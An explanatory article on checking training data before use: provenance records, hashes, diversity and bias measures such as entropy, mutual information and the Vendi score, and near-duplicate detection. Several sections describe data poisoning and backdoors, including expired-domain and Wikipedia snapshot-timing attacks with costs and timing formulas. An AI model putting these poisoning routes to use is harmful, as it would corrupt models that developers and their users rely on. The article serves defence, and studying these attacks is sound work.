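# Diversity checks and anomaly detection as data provenance controls in machine learning

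## Data provenance and the checks made before training

Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they changed. In machine learning, this data is the text, images or tables that developers gather to train a model from scratch or to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further for a particular job. Models learn their behaviour from this data, so a fault in it, whether accidental or planted, can become a fault in the model. Many organisations therefore run intake checks, which are tests that a dataset must pass before anyone may train on it. Some intake checks compare the data with its paperwork or with a cryptographic fingerprint. Others measure how varied the content is and whether some records or batches look out of place. These measurements add to the paperwork and fingerprints but cannot replace them.

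### From supplier to training run

Suppose a carmaker buys 100,000 photographs of road signs from a supplier to fine-tune an image classifier. Each photograph has a label, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50".

The supplier's staff collect photographs from their own cameras and from websites. For each one, they record the source, the date, the licence and the person who chose the label. This log starts the provenance record. Collection is also the best time to compute a hash of each file, a short string derived from the file's bytes that changes if even one byte changes.

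When the carmaker downloads the data, it computes the hashes again and compares them with the supplier's. This is simple when the supplier sends the files themselves. But many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and the buyer fetches each picture from whoever runs the website at that point. *Development-time threats*, a chapter in the AI security guide from OWASP, a software-security foundation, warns about relying on such links and calls for a hash on every entry.

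Most of the measuring happens at the next stage, intake. The carmaker's engineers open the files, count labels, countries and weather conditions, measure variety, compare the dataset with data they accepted earlier, and score how unusual individual photographs are. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued jointly with American, British and New Zealand agencies, also places verification here, before the data enters the organisation's own store, and tells the buyer to sign the dataset digitally as it goes in.

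Data flagged by the checks goes into quarantine, a holding area that training jobs cannot read, until someone decides to release, repair or reject it. A named person then approves a specific version of the dataset. The validation report records which checks the engineers ran on that version, what they found and what they decided.

Files can change in the weeks that may pass between approval and training. The agencies therefore want developers to verify the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database, and to abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. OWASP also recommends keeping external data, data engineering and training in separate areas with separate access rights, so that an intruder who can edit raw downloads does not automatically gain access to the approved copy.

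### Three kinds of evidence

The carmaker now has three kinds of evidence about its photographs: a provenance record of their history, a hash that shows they have not changed since it was computed, and a statistical check that describes what they look like.

The hash is the most exact of these checks and also the narrowest. The buyer accepts the file that arrives, *x′*, if *H*(*x′*) = *H*(*x*), where *x* is the file that was originally hashed and *H* is the hash function (usually SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits). Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 value, so a match is very strong evidence that *x′* and *x* are identical. It doesn't show what happened to *x* before it was hashed.

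Each kind of evidence can look fine while another fails:

| What happened to the photographs | Provenance record | Hash | Statistical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee of the supplier slips in poisoned photographs, and the supplier then hashes and signs the set | Passes | Passes | May fail, if the additions look unusual |
| A website re-encodes its pictures to save space | Passes | Fails | Passes |
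| A stranger buys a lapsed web domain and swaps in ordinary-looking pictures | Passes on paper, since the address is the same | Fails, if anyone hashed the originals | Probably passes |
| The supplier photographed only in summer | Passes | Passes | Fails on a tally of seasons |
| A contractor hands over varied, sound photographs and cannot say where they came from | Fails | Passes from the day of receipt | Passes |

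People most often misjudge the case of the dishonest employee. The signature is genuine, the chain of custody has no gap, and every hash matches, because the supplier signed a file that was already poisoned. Only inspecting the content might reveal the problem, and the chance of that may be small. With the contractor's photographs, by contrast, inspecting the content cannot establish whether the carmaker has the right to use them. It therefore makes little sense to average the three into one "trust score", where a strong result on one would hide a failure on another.

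### The faults to catch

Accidental corruption is unintended damage to data, such as files cut short, labels shifted down by one row, a batch loaded twice, or (an example from the joint guidance) an upstream field that switches from miles to kilometres. In skewed data, every record may be correct, but the mix of groups, sources or conditions differs from the mix where the model will be used. For example, images of road signs from one country in dry weather are skewed for a car that will be sold across a continent.

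A poisoned record is a training example that someone inserted or altered on purpose to change how the trained model behaves. What the attacker wants from it varies. The US standards institute NIST (2025) has published a taxonomy that sorts attacks partly by the property they violate, which the OECD lists as availability, integrity and privacy. For training data the most useful division is between poisoning that makes the model worse in general and poisoning that changes its behaviour in chosen cases:

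- Poisoning that lowers general accuracy makes the classifier worse at signs of every kind, for instance through thousands of wrong labels.
- Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on one chosen input, say a photograph of the stop sign at a particular junction, and leaves the rest alone.
- A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The classifier reads stop signs correctly until one carries a small yellow sticker, and then reads "speed limit 50".

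An ordinary accuracy test after training has a good chance of exposing data poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy. It will usually miss a backdoor, because the model still classifies test photographs correctly when they lack the trigger, such as a sticker. It will also miss a targeted attack unless the test happens to include the target.

The term "clean-label poisoning" describes how an attack is disguised rather than what it aims to do, so it can apply to both targeted attacks and backdoors. Every altered record keeps a label that looks correct, as when a subtly modified picture of a stop sign is labeled "stop". This defeats the most natural human check, which is to look at a picture and ask whether the label fits.

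### Two ways into a web-scale dataset

Much of the research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already place records in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so without access to the developer's systems.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that are lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a public dataset of captions and web addresses for about 400 million images. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed name controls what its old addresses return, so later users may download a different image from the one the curator saw. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or of COYO-700M, a similar set of 747 million images (roughly 75,000). For $1,000, the share rose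 to at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already lapsed.

Carlini and colleagues bought several lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and answered every request with "not found". In six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

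Large models tolerate a lot of random label noise, but a small amount of deliberate noise can change their behavior. In a private copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the set) from domains that could have been bought for $1,000. They left the captions unchanged because buying a domain doesn't let an attacker edit them. After training, the attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, it made an image-safety filter mark a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

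The other route, frontrunning poisoning, is a matter of timing. Volunteers often revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but language-model developers train on periodic snapshots, and a bad edit that is live at the moment of capture stays in the snapshot for good. In 2022 the English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and the 20th of each month, and parallel programs read the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict the capture time *t* of article *i* from the previous snapshot:

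*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*ᵢ,prev − *t*₀,prev)

Here *t*₀ is the start of the new snapshot and "prev" marks times from the previous one. If the previous snapshot reached an article seven hours and ten minutes after it began, the next should reach it after about the same time. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour. An attacker must edit the article before the snapshot captures it, but late enough that moderators don't revert the edit first. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Given these timing constraints, the team estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2%.

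That figure measures only the window that the timing leaves open, assuming no other defence. The researchers expected address bans and limits on editing rates to keep a real attacker well below it, and they made no edits to test it. They also searched LAION-400M and an older set, CC3M, for domains that had changed hands and begun serving different images, and found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack.

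### What has changed since

After the disclosure, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images, but three large datasets released later in 2023 did not. Hashes help only if someone checks the downloaded images against them. Two older face datasets already had hashes before the disclosure, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets, computes a hash for each image by default, but users must turn on the comparison with the published hash.

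Strict hash comparison can reject many harmless images. CC3M had 3.3 million images in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Discarding every mismatch would remove 1.8 million images, 62% of those still online, although most had probably only been resized or re-encoded. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when an image is resized, would keep more of them, but attackers can craft images that match the original's perceptual hash. A mismatched hash shows only that a file has changed, so anyone who wants to keep these images has to examine what they show, and statistical checks can help with this.

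Wikipedia's snapshots have also changed, though apparently not for security reasons. In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish a new family of export files and to cut snapshots from two a month to one, according to a ticket in its task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes how the new files come from a table in Wikimedia's central data store instead of the old capture process. The 6.5% estimate was for the old process and does not apply to the new files. But a Wikimedia engineer wrote in the January ticket that there was no plan to remove the old system's file of current articles, which is an obvious choice for anyone who wants encyclopedia text without the edit history. The timing attack may well still work on that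 file, though once a month instead of twice.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a broader route for poisoning, through comments that outsiders post on other people's websites. Using saved copies of pages, they tracked planted comments through text extraction and the filters of a modern training corpus. They estimated that a comment planted on a random page from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most such corpora, has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final corpus. Wikipedia, for comparison, makes up 0.067% of the documents in the corpus they examined. Such low rates matter because, as Graf and colleagues note, earlier work had planted a backdoor with 250 documents.

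The filters removed most pages with comments, whether or not the comments were poisoned. About 5.5% of the pages with planted comments got through, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. Quality filters of this kind reduce the amount of poisoned text along with everything else, but they do not detect it. Hashing does not detect it either, because the comment is already on the page when the crawler first arrives.

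### The joint guidance of May 2025

The carmaker's intake procedure partly follows guidance from six agencies: the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers all three kinds of evidence.

The agencies advise organisations to prefer authoritative sources and to log the path data takes through a system in a signed, append-only ledger. They suggest that buyers consider requiring formal certification that a supplier's data contains no known compromised material. Curators should attach a hash to all raw data and periodically re-download it to look for changes, while users should check the hashes on download and discard any data that fails. The agencies also recommend running anomaly detection before training, removing duplicates, regularly auditing whether the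 data is representative, and cleaning the data again before every training or fine-tuning run. They also give a rule of thumb for distinguishing gradual drift from an attack.

The agencies' list of places to put checks is sound, but they give much less detail on how well the checks work. They write that anomaly detection algorithms make it possible to isolate and eliminate poisoned inputs, but they name no detector, threshold or error rate. Their claim holds for poison that deviates statistically from the rest of the data, but clean-label poison is designed to avoid deviating. They repeat the 6.5% figure for Wikipedia without the caveat about bans and rate limits. They also advise that "suspicious data should not be stored", which, taken literally, would rule out quarantine. A sensible reading is that suspicious data should stay out of the training store, because an organisation that deletes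 it at once loses the means to find out who altered it or whether the alarm was false.

Data crawled from the open web is hard to verify because no curator vouches for the pages and there is no original version to check a hash against. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to alter many of them. This rule discards whatever appears in only one place, which may include much of the dataset's variety. The agencies say it is currently impractical to prescribe precise filtering methods for builders of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, and they describe the filtering of bad data as "a best-effort endeavor". They ask those builders to publish test results showing how well their filters work. They recommend that organisations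 without the resources for the necessary checking avoid web-crawled data entirely until some infrastructure for trust exists.

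## Checking who and what a dataset represents

The joint guidance advises regular audits of whether data is representative but does not specify a method. The easiest first step is to count records by label and by metadata such as source, region, language, device and date. Most datasets include labels and some of this metadata, and an engineer can tally these fields for a million records in seconds without opening any images.

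### Effective number and evenness

Suppose a hospital group buys 10,000 photographs of skin lesions to train a classifier for skin cancer. They come from four hospitals, with 9,700 from hospital A and 100 each from B, C and D. A plain count gives four sources, which sounds reasonably varied. Shannon entropy takes the shares into account:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of records from source *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 when every record comes from one source. With *S* sources, it reaches its maximum, ln *S*, when all of them are equally common. For the four hospitals:

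*H* = −(0.97 × ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 × ln 0.01) ≈ 0.168

That number is hard to read as an amount of variety. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), compares two wildlife communities, one with eight equally common species and one with sixteen. Most people would call the second twice as diverse, yet its entropy is only a third higher (4 bits against 3). Jost's remedy is to ask how many equally common kinds would produce the same entropy. The answer is the effective number:

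*D* = exp(*H*) = exp(0.168) ≈ 1.18

So the photographs are only slightly more varied in their sources than if they had all come from one hospital. Evenness puts entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by its maximum:

*J* = *H* / ln *S* = 0.168 / 1.386 ≈ 0.12

Real datasets can be lopsided too. In GLOBE, a set of English speech recordings, nearly 70% of the training data is labeled "United States English" and around 25% "England English", according to *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025). Even if 100 other accents shared the remaining 5% equally, the effective number of accents would be only about 2.7. Entropy hardly changes if one of those rare accents disappears, so the raw counts are still worth keeping.

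Evenness can be high even when expected sources are missing, because *S* usually counts only the sources that appear in the data. If hospitals A and B had each sent 5,000 photographs and the other two had sent none, evenness would be 1, its maximum. The effective number would be 2, so anyone who expected four hospitals should notice the discrepancy.

### Even is not the same as representative

Entropy and evenness describe a dataset without reference to the world outside it. In their University of York guidance, *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson distinguish "balanced" data, an internal property, from "complete" data, which they judge against the setting where the model will operate. They also ask whether the data is relevant. A dataset of German road signs is no use for a car on British roads, however evenly it covers the German ones.

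To check representativeness, the hospital group therefore needs a target, a stated mix of cases it expects the model to meet. Suppose its admission records show that 40% of future patients will come from hospital A, 30% from B, 20% from C and 10% from D. The total variation distance, ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|, is a simple measure of mismatch, where *p*ᵢ is hospital *i*'s share of the dataset and *q*ᵢ is its target share. It equals the fraction of records the group would have to replace to match the target.

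| | A | B | C | D | Evenness | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.92 | 0 |
| Dataset as bought | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Perfectly even dataset | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The even dataset is closer to the target than the purchased one, but it doesn't match. If the group planned to use the model only at hospital A, the purchased dataset would be closer, at 0.03 from the target compared with 0.75 for the even one.

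Matching the target population isn't always the right aim. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) separates "reflection", where the sample copies the proportions of the population, from "coverage", where it includes enough of every relevant kind. The two aims conflict. A sample that copies the population may contain too few patients with a rare cancer for a model to learn from, so a developer may deliberately include more of them. People often say "representative" without saying which aim they mean. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets in a special track of NeurIPS 2021, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that 66 appealed to coverage and 15 to a miniature of the population, with some appealing to both, while ten simply asserted that their data was representative.

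The organisation that will deploy the model has to choose the target population, because a supplier seldom knows where its customers will use the data. Admission records, a census, traffic surveys or the logs of an existing product can supply figures for that population, but the organisation still has to decide, for example, whether it means everyone in the region or only the patients whom a doctor refers for a skin check. Those two groups may differ in age, income and skin tone, so a dataset could represent one but not the other. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require representative data for some systems.

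Sometimes there are no figures for the population a dataset is meant to represent. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. A developer who trains a general-purpose language model on web text is roughly in this position, but can still set a coverage goal, such as a minimum number of documents in each of 50 languages, and check the dataset against it. Targets set for one population also stop being valid when the model is used on another. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) argues that a perfect match to one population is no evidence about performance in another.

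### When a field gives away the label

Counting one field at a time can miss a serious problem. A new set of 10,000 lesion photographs might be split evenly between cancerous and harmless lesions, and also between hospitals A and B, so both fields have an evenness of 1. But if every cancerous lesion comes from A and every harmless one from B, a model can score perfectly by learning to recognise the hospital, without learning anything about cancer.

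A model can tell which hospital an image came from without being given the hospital's name. Camelyon17 is a dataset of microscope images of healthy tissue and breast-cancer metastases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows that its images from one hospital have a pink cast, while those from another are more purple. Differences in lighting, cropping or compression could reveal the source just as well.

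Mutual information measures how much one field tells about another. For a label *Y* and a metadata field *M*:

*I*(*Y*; *M*) = Σ *P*(*y*, *m*) ln [ *P*(*y*, *m*) / (*P*(*y*) *P*(*m*)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of label and field value, and a combination that never occurs adds nothing. If label and hospital were independent, each of the four combinations would hold a quarter of the records, every logarithm would be ln 1 = 0, and the mutual information would be 0. In the paired dataset, only two combinations occur, each with half the records:

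*I* = 2 × 0.5 × ln (0.5 / 0.25) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The entropy of the label is also ln 2, so knowing the hospital removes all uncertainty about the diagnosis. Dividing the mutual information by the label entropy gives a normalised score of 1.

Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, pooled 5,814 mouse-skull scans from 23 studies. They trained one neural network to tell mutant mice from controls and another to assign each mutant one of 16 gene labels. The networks reached 87% and 85% accuracy, respectively. However, each gene label came from a single study, and knowing the study removed 69% of the uncertainty about the label. A simple classifier that used only metadata named the right gene 72% of the time. A classifier given only the study told mutants from controls as well as the neural network did.

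Because of the shortcut, the network misclassified 68% of the controls from studies that also contained mutants. Most controls came from studies without mutants, and the network mistook only 4% of those for mutants. Schuler and Schuler recommend comparing any model with a metadata-only classifier instead of with chance. Such a classifier is also useful before training, and can detect combinations of fields that predict the label even when no single field does.

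A similar test works even when nobody recorded the source. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined a popular collection of brain MRI scans that its creator had merged from three sources. They trained a small classifier on file properties such as pixel dimensions, file size and JPEG settings, with no access to the images. It separated scans with tumours from scans without them at a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) of 0.959, on a par with standard image networks. The result shows that source and diagnosis are so closely linked in this collection that a high score is poor evidence that a model can recognise tumours. It doesn't show how the image networks classify scans, because they aren't given file sizes.

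### How DataEval computes these measures

DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* explains how an open-source toolkit for image datasets turns these ideas into scores. Its diversity function can report evenness as defined above, but by default it uses another effective number, the inverse Simpson index 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², which gives more weight to the commonest kinds. It rescales this to run from 0 to 1:

*d′* = (1/Σ*p*ᵢ² − 1) / (*S* − 1)

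For the 9,700/100/100/100 dataset, 1/Σ*p*ᵢ² is about 1.06, so *d′* is about 0.02, compared with an evenness of 0.12. Because the same data can produce such different scores, a score means little unless the engineer also records which formula produced it. DataEval flags any field that scores 0.5 or less and repeats the calculation within each class. The per-class calculation can reveal, for example, that every photograph of one rare cancer came from the same clinic.

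DataEval's balance function computes mutual information between each metadata field and the label, and between pairs of fields. For categorical fields, it divides the result by the smaller of the two entropies. The choice of divisor can change the score a lot. In the mouse data, each gene label determines the study, so DataEval's formula would give 1.0, while Schuler and Schuler's gives 0.69.

By default, DataEval flags a class when its score against any field exceeds 0.3, which is a lenient threshold. Suppose hospital A supplies 80% of the cancerous lesions and 20% of the harmless ones, and hospital B supplies the rest. Someone who guesses the diagnosis from the hospital alone will be right 80% of the time, yet the normalised mutual information is only 0.28, so the field passes. DataEval also has an experimental function, parity, which measures association with Cramér's *V* instead. On the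 same photographs, *V* is 0.6, well above parity's default threshold, which is also 0.3.

Mutual information can also produce false alarms, because it tends to come out too high when a field has many distinct values and few records for each. In an example from DataEval's manual, the record's ID number scores 0.58 against the class label, while location, weather and time of day all score below 0.07. A unique ID matches each record in the dataset to its label but can't predict the label of a new record. DataEval can also sort numerical fields such as time of day into bins automatically, and the bin edges affect the scores.

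Coverage, the toolkit's third measure, uses embeddings instead of metadata. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model assigns to images so that similar images lie close together. One version of the measure flags an image if fewer than *k* others lie within a fixed radius of it. The second version measures the distance from each image to its *k*-th nearest neighbour and flags a chosen percentage of images with the largest distances. Because the second version flags the same share of any dataset, it can help to find isolated images but can't show whether a dataset's coverage is adequate.

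The right response to a flagged link depends on its cause. DataEval's *Acting on Results* distinguishes links that come from how the data was collected from links that are inherent in the task. If all images of one class date from summer and all images of another from winter, the engineer can fix the problem by collecting images of each class in the other season. If one kind of object tends to be larger than another in reality, collecting more data won't remove the link, and the engineer can only document it.

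### How much skew costs

A skewed dataset doesn't always produce a model that works badly for the smaller group. Alqarni, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*. They trained models to outline the prostate on scans from one London hospital trust, all from the same type of scanner. Each training set had 24 patients, of whom 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were Black and the rest White. They tested each model on 32 pairs of Black and White patients, matched for age and prostate volume.

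Models trained only on White patients did significantly worse on Black patients than on White patients, as measured by the Dice score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's. The gap narrowed by about 0.006 for every additional 25 percentage points of Black patients in the training set, or roughly 0.024 across the whole range, which is small. The finding is only suggestive because the training sets were tiny and the team made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Training sets split evenly between Black and White patients gave the best results for both groups on most measures.

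In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured digits. They raised one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps while keeping the total fixed. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none from that source, but a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any.

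When Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned two large radiology models, balancing the data by imaging procedure or viewing angle raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The distance between groups in the model's internal representation predicted this difference. A group's share of the original training data and the model's initial accuracy on that group did not reliably predict it. An organisation with a limited budget for new data might therefore look first at devices and sources. But these experiments used coarse groups such as white and non-white, and they warn that finding no effect for such groups doesn't show that ethnicity is irrelevant.

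Training time also affects how well a model learns small groups. In *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025), high-income women made up 3% of a census dataset used to predict income, and the model reached the required accuracy on them much later than on the data as a whole. A team that stops training once overall accuracy looks good may stop before the model has learned the small group.

### What metadata can't reveal

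Checks on labels and metadata fail if the fields are empty. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* had to leave out analysis by skin tone because its image collections had no usable record of it. Such omissions are common. *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses* reviewed 140 studies of AI for diagnosing genital skin conditions and infections, and found that only five evaluated performance by skin tone and two by race and ethnicity. Alqarni and colleagues also trained a model on data from 385 patients in public datasets that don't record race. The model showed no significant gap in Dice score, but the extent of any racial skew in its training data is unknown.

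False entries are harder to notice than missing ones. A supplier can enter "four hospitals" in a spreadsheet even if that is untrue, and entropy is calculated only from the spreadsheet. For the same reason, these checks offer almost no protection against poisoning. An attacker who adds 100 poisoned photographs, with hospitals and diagnoses in the same proportions as the rest, does not change the effective number, evenness or mutual information.

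Some important attributes are never recorded. The mouse dataset lists each animal's study, strain and sex but not the scanner or batch, so its metadata cannot show whether a particular scanner was associated with a particular gene. A dataset can score low on every recorded field and still contain a perfect shortcut through an unrecorded one.

Splitting a dataset by several fields at once quickly leaves few examples in each group. If the hospital group splits its 10,000 photographs by four hospitals, two sexes, five age bands, six skin tones and two diagnoses, it gets 480 combinations, with an average of about 21 photographs each. But hospitals B, C and D have only 100 photographs each to spread over 120 combinations, so most of those combinations would have one photograph or none. In one of the collections that the skin-lesion triage study used, patients under 40 contributed 209 images, of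 which 159 showed ordinary moles and 2 showed melanoma. The model's overall accuracy was highest in this age group, but two melanomas are far too few to tell whether it can find melanoma in young people.

DataEval's parity function marks combinations with fewer than five records as too sparse to test, so the lack of a bias warning for them is not evidence that they are unbiased. Researchers sometimes merge small groups to get a large enough sample. *Assessing body composition via a smartphone computer vision application* put all ethnic minorities into one category for this reason, which makes the statistics more stable but hides any differences between those groups.

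A dataset's labels may be biased. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients with light skin and 1,000 with dark skin, and 200 in each group have melanoma. If the doctors who label the photographs miss half the melanomas on dark skin, the dataset will show 200 cases among patients with light skin and 100 among those with dark skin. Measuring mutual information will reveal a link between skin tone and diagnosis, but not whether the disease is rarer on dark skin or the doctors are worse at spotting it there. An engineer who trusts the labels may conclude that the data reflects the population correctly and train a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes. To find out whether the labels are right, someone has to check a sample of the diagnoses against better evidence, such as biopsies.

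## Measuring how varied the content is

Engineers can also measure variety from the items themselves, without metadata. They use a model to turn each photograph or text into an embedding, compare the embeddings in pairs, and combine the comparisons into a single number.

Engineers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity. They scale every embedding to length 1, then multiply two of them number by number and add up the products. The result is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

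### Four ways to summarise the comparisons

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance over all pairs of items. It is popular and easy to explain, but it flattens out quickly as the number of kinds grows. In a large dataset of *k* equally common, fully distinct kinds, it is about 1 − 1/*k*, so going from 10 kinds to 50 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98.

Nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from each item to its closest neighbour. It falls towards zero when most items have a near-copy, but it is a poor measure of the overall spread.

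To measure cluster entropy, an engineer sorts the embeddings into groups with an algorithm such as k-means, then computes the Shannon entropy from each group's share of the data, as for the four hospitals. The result depends on how many groups the engineer chooses.

The Vendi score needs no groups. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define it as the effective number of unique items in a dataset. It requires no labels and no second dataset for comparison, though the user must choose how to measure similarity. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all *n* items, with 1s on the diagonal because every item is identical to itself. Dividing the table by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the dataset that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential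 of their entropy:

*V* = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two items with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. These give a score of 1.38, so the pair counts as closer to one item than to two.

If a set contains two identical As and two identical Bs, and A and B have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is exp(ln 2) = 2. Adding one unrelated item, C, changes the eigenvalues to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 (plus zeros) and raises the score to 2.87.

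| Dataset | Mean pairwise distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Cluster entropy (one group per kind) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 4.00 |
| A, A, B, B | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| A, A, B, B and another A | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| A, A, B, B and an unrelated C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 2.87 |

Adding C raises all four measures, whether C is a photograph of a rare cancer that the dataset badly needed or a file of random static. A higher diversity score can therefore mean worse data. For example, if a faulty download garbles a thousand files, each in a different way, the dataset may well look more varied than before.

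### How little a small group moves the score

Poisoned records add something new to the dataset, but they change its diversity score very little, so the score is a poor way to detect them.

Suppose a dataset has entropy *H*, and an attacker adds identical items that have zero similarity to everything else, until they make up a share *e* of the total. The similarity table splits into two separate blocks. Every old eigenvalue shrinks by a factor of (1 − *e*), and the new block contributes a single eigenvalue, *e*. The new entropy is:

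*H*′ = −Σ (1 − *e*)λᵢ ln[(1 − *e*)λᵢ] − *e* ln *e* = (1 − *e*)*H* + *h*(*e*)

Here *h*(*e*) = −*e* ln *e* − (1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*), the entropy of a two-way split. For a dataset with a Vendi score of 1,000, *H* = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9078. If the attacker's share is 0.0001, or 100 records in a million, the entropy becomes about 6.9081 and the score rises by 0.03% to 1,000.33.

The formula also means that a group of identical items can raise the score by at most 1, which happens when *e* = 1/(*V* + 1), about 0.1% here. Above a share of roughly 0.27%, the copies make the score lower than it would be without them. If an attacker's 100 records were all completely unlike one another, they would move the score by about 0.08%. Carlini and colleagues' attack replaced 0.00025% of LAION-400M, which on the same assumptions would move a score of 1,000 by 0.002%. Poison that resembles the sound data will usually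 have even less effect.

Sampling makes this worse. Engineers often compute diversity on a random sample to save time, and a sample of 10,000 from that million has a 37% chance of containing none of the 100 poisoned records.

### Duplication and collapsed sources

Large faults can lower the Vendi score noticeably. If a loading error repeats one unusual record until its copies make up a tenth of the dataset, the score falls from 1,000 to about 694 by the same formula.

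*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) describes a family of related scores that give more or less weight to rare items. For detecting duplicates, it recommends the score of infinite order, which is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In this example, that score would fall from 1,000 to 10. For measuring diversity, it recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5, which respond more to rare items. These lower orders still don't help find poison, because even at order 0.1 the 100 identical records in a million would change the score by only about 0.09%.

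The Vendi score does not change if a script loads the entire dataset twice, because every kind of item keeps its share. For example, A, B and A, A, B, B both score 2. Nearest-neighbour distance, by contrast, would fall to zero. In *Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space*, Ba, Abolhasani and Pan (2025) list as a principle that adding any duplicate should leave diversity unchanged, and they propose a measure based on the shape of the data that follows it. That may be sensible for ranking datasets, but it would be a defect at intake because the measure could not reveal mass duplication at all.

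Diversity measures should also detect when a data source collapses to a narrower range of content. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) measured samples of 1,000 lines of text. The Vendi score was 90 for news alone, 138 with scientific abstracts added, 179 with GitHub text also added, and 203 with YouTube text as well. Mean pairwise distance rose from 0.81 to 0.95 over the same four mixtures. If a collection script that normally draws on all four sources silently starts fetching only news, the Vendi score would fall by more than half, which would be hard to miss.

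The same team used voice embeddings to score recordings of 327 sentences, split among two, three, four or five speakers. The score rose from 12.6 for two speakers to 26.5 for five. The score could therefore help check a supplier's claim about the number of speakers, but only by comparison with recordings where that number is known, because the score doesn't equal the number of speakers.

### Finding near-duplicates

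A diversity score can suggest that a dataset contains many copies without identifying them. Comparing SHA-256 hashes finds exact copies, but changing a single comma changes the hash, so finding near-copies requires another method.

The standard method for text breaks each document into short overlapping sequences. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with seven characters per sequence. The similarity of two documents is their Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, "red stop sign" contains seven such sequences and "red stop signs" contains the same seven plus one more, so their similarity is 0.875. The team's threshold for calling two training samples duplicates is 0.95, so this pair would not count as duplicates. In a text of 1,000 characters, changing one letter in the middle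 leaves a similarity of about 0.99, so the two versions would count as duplicates.

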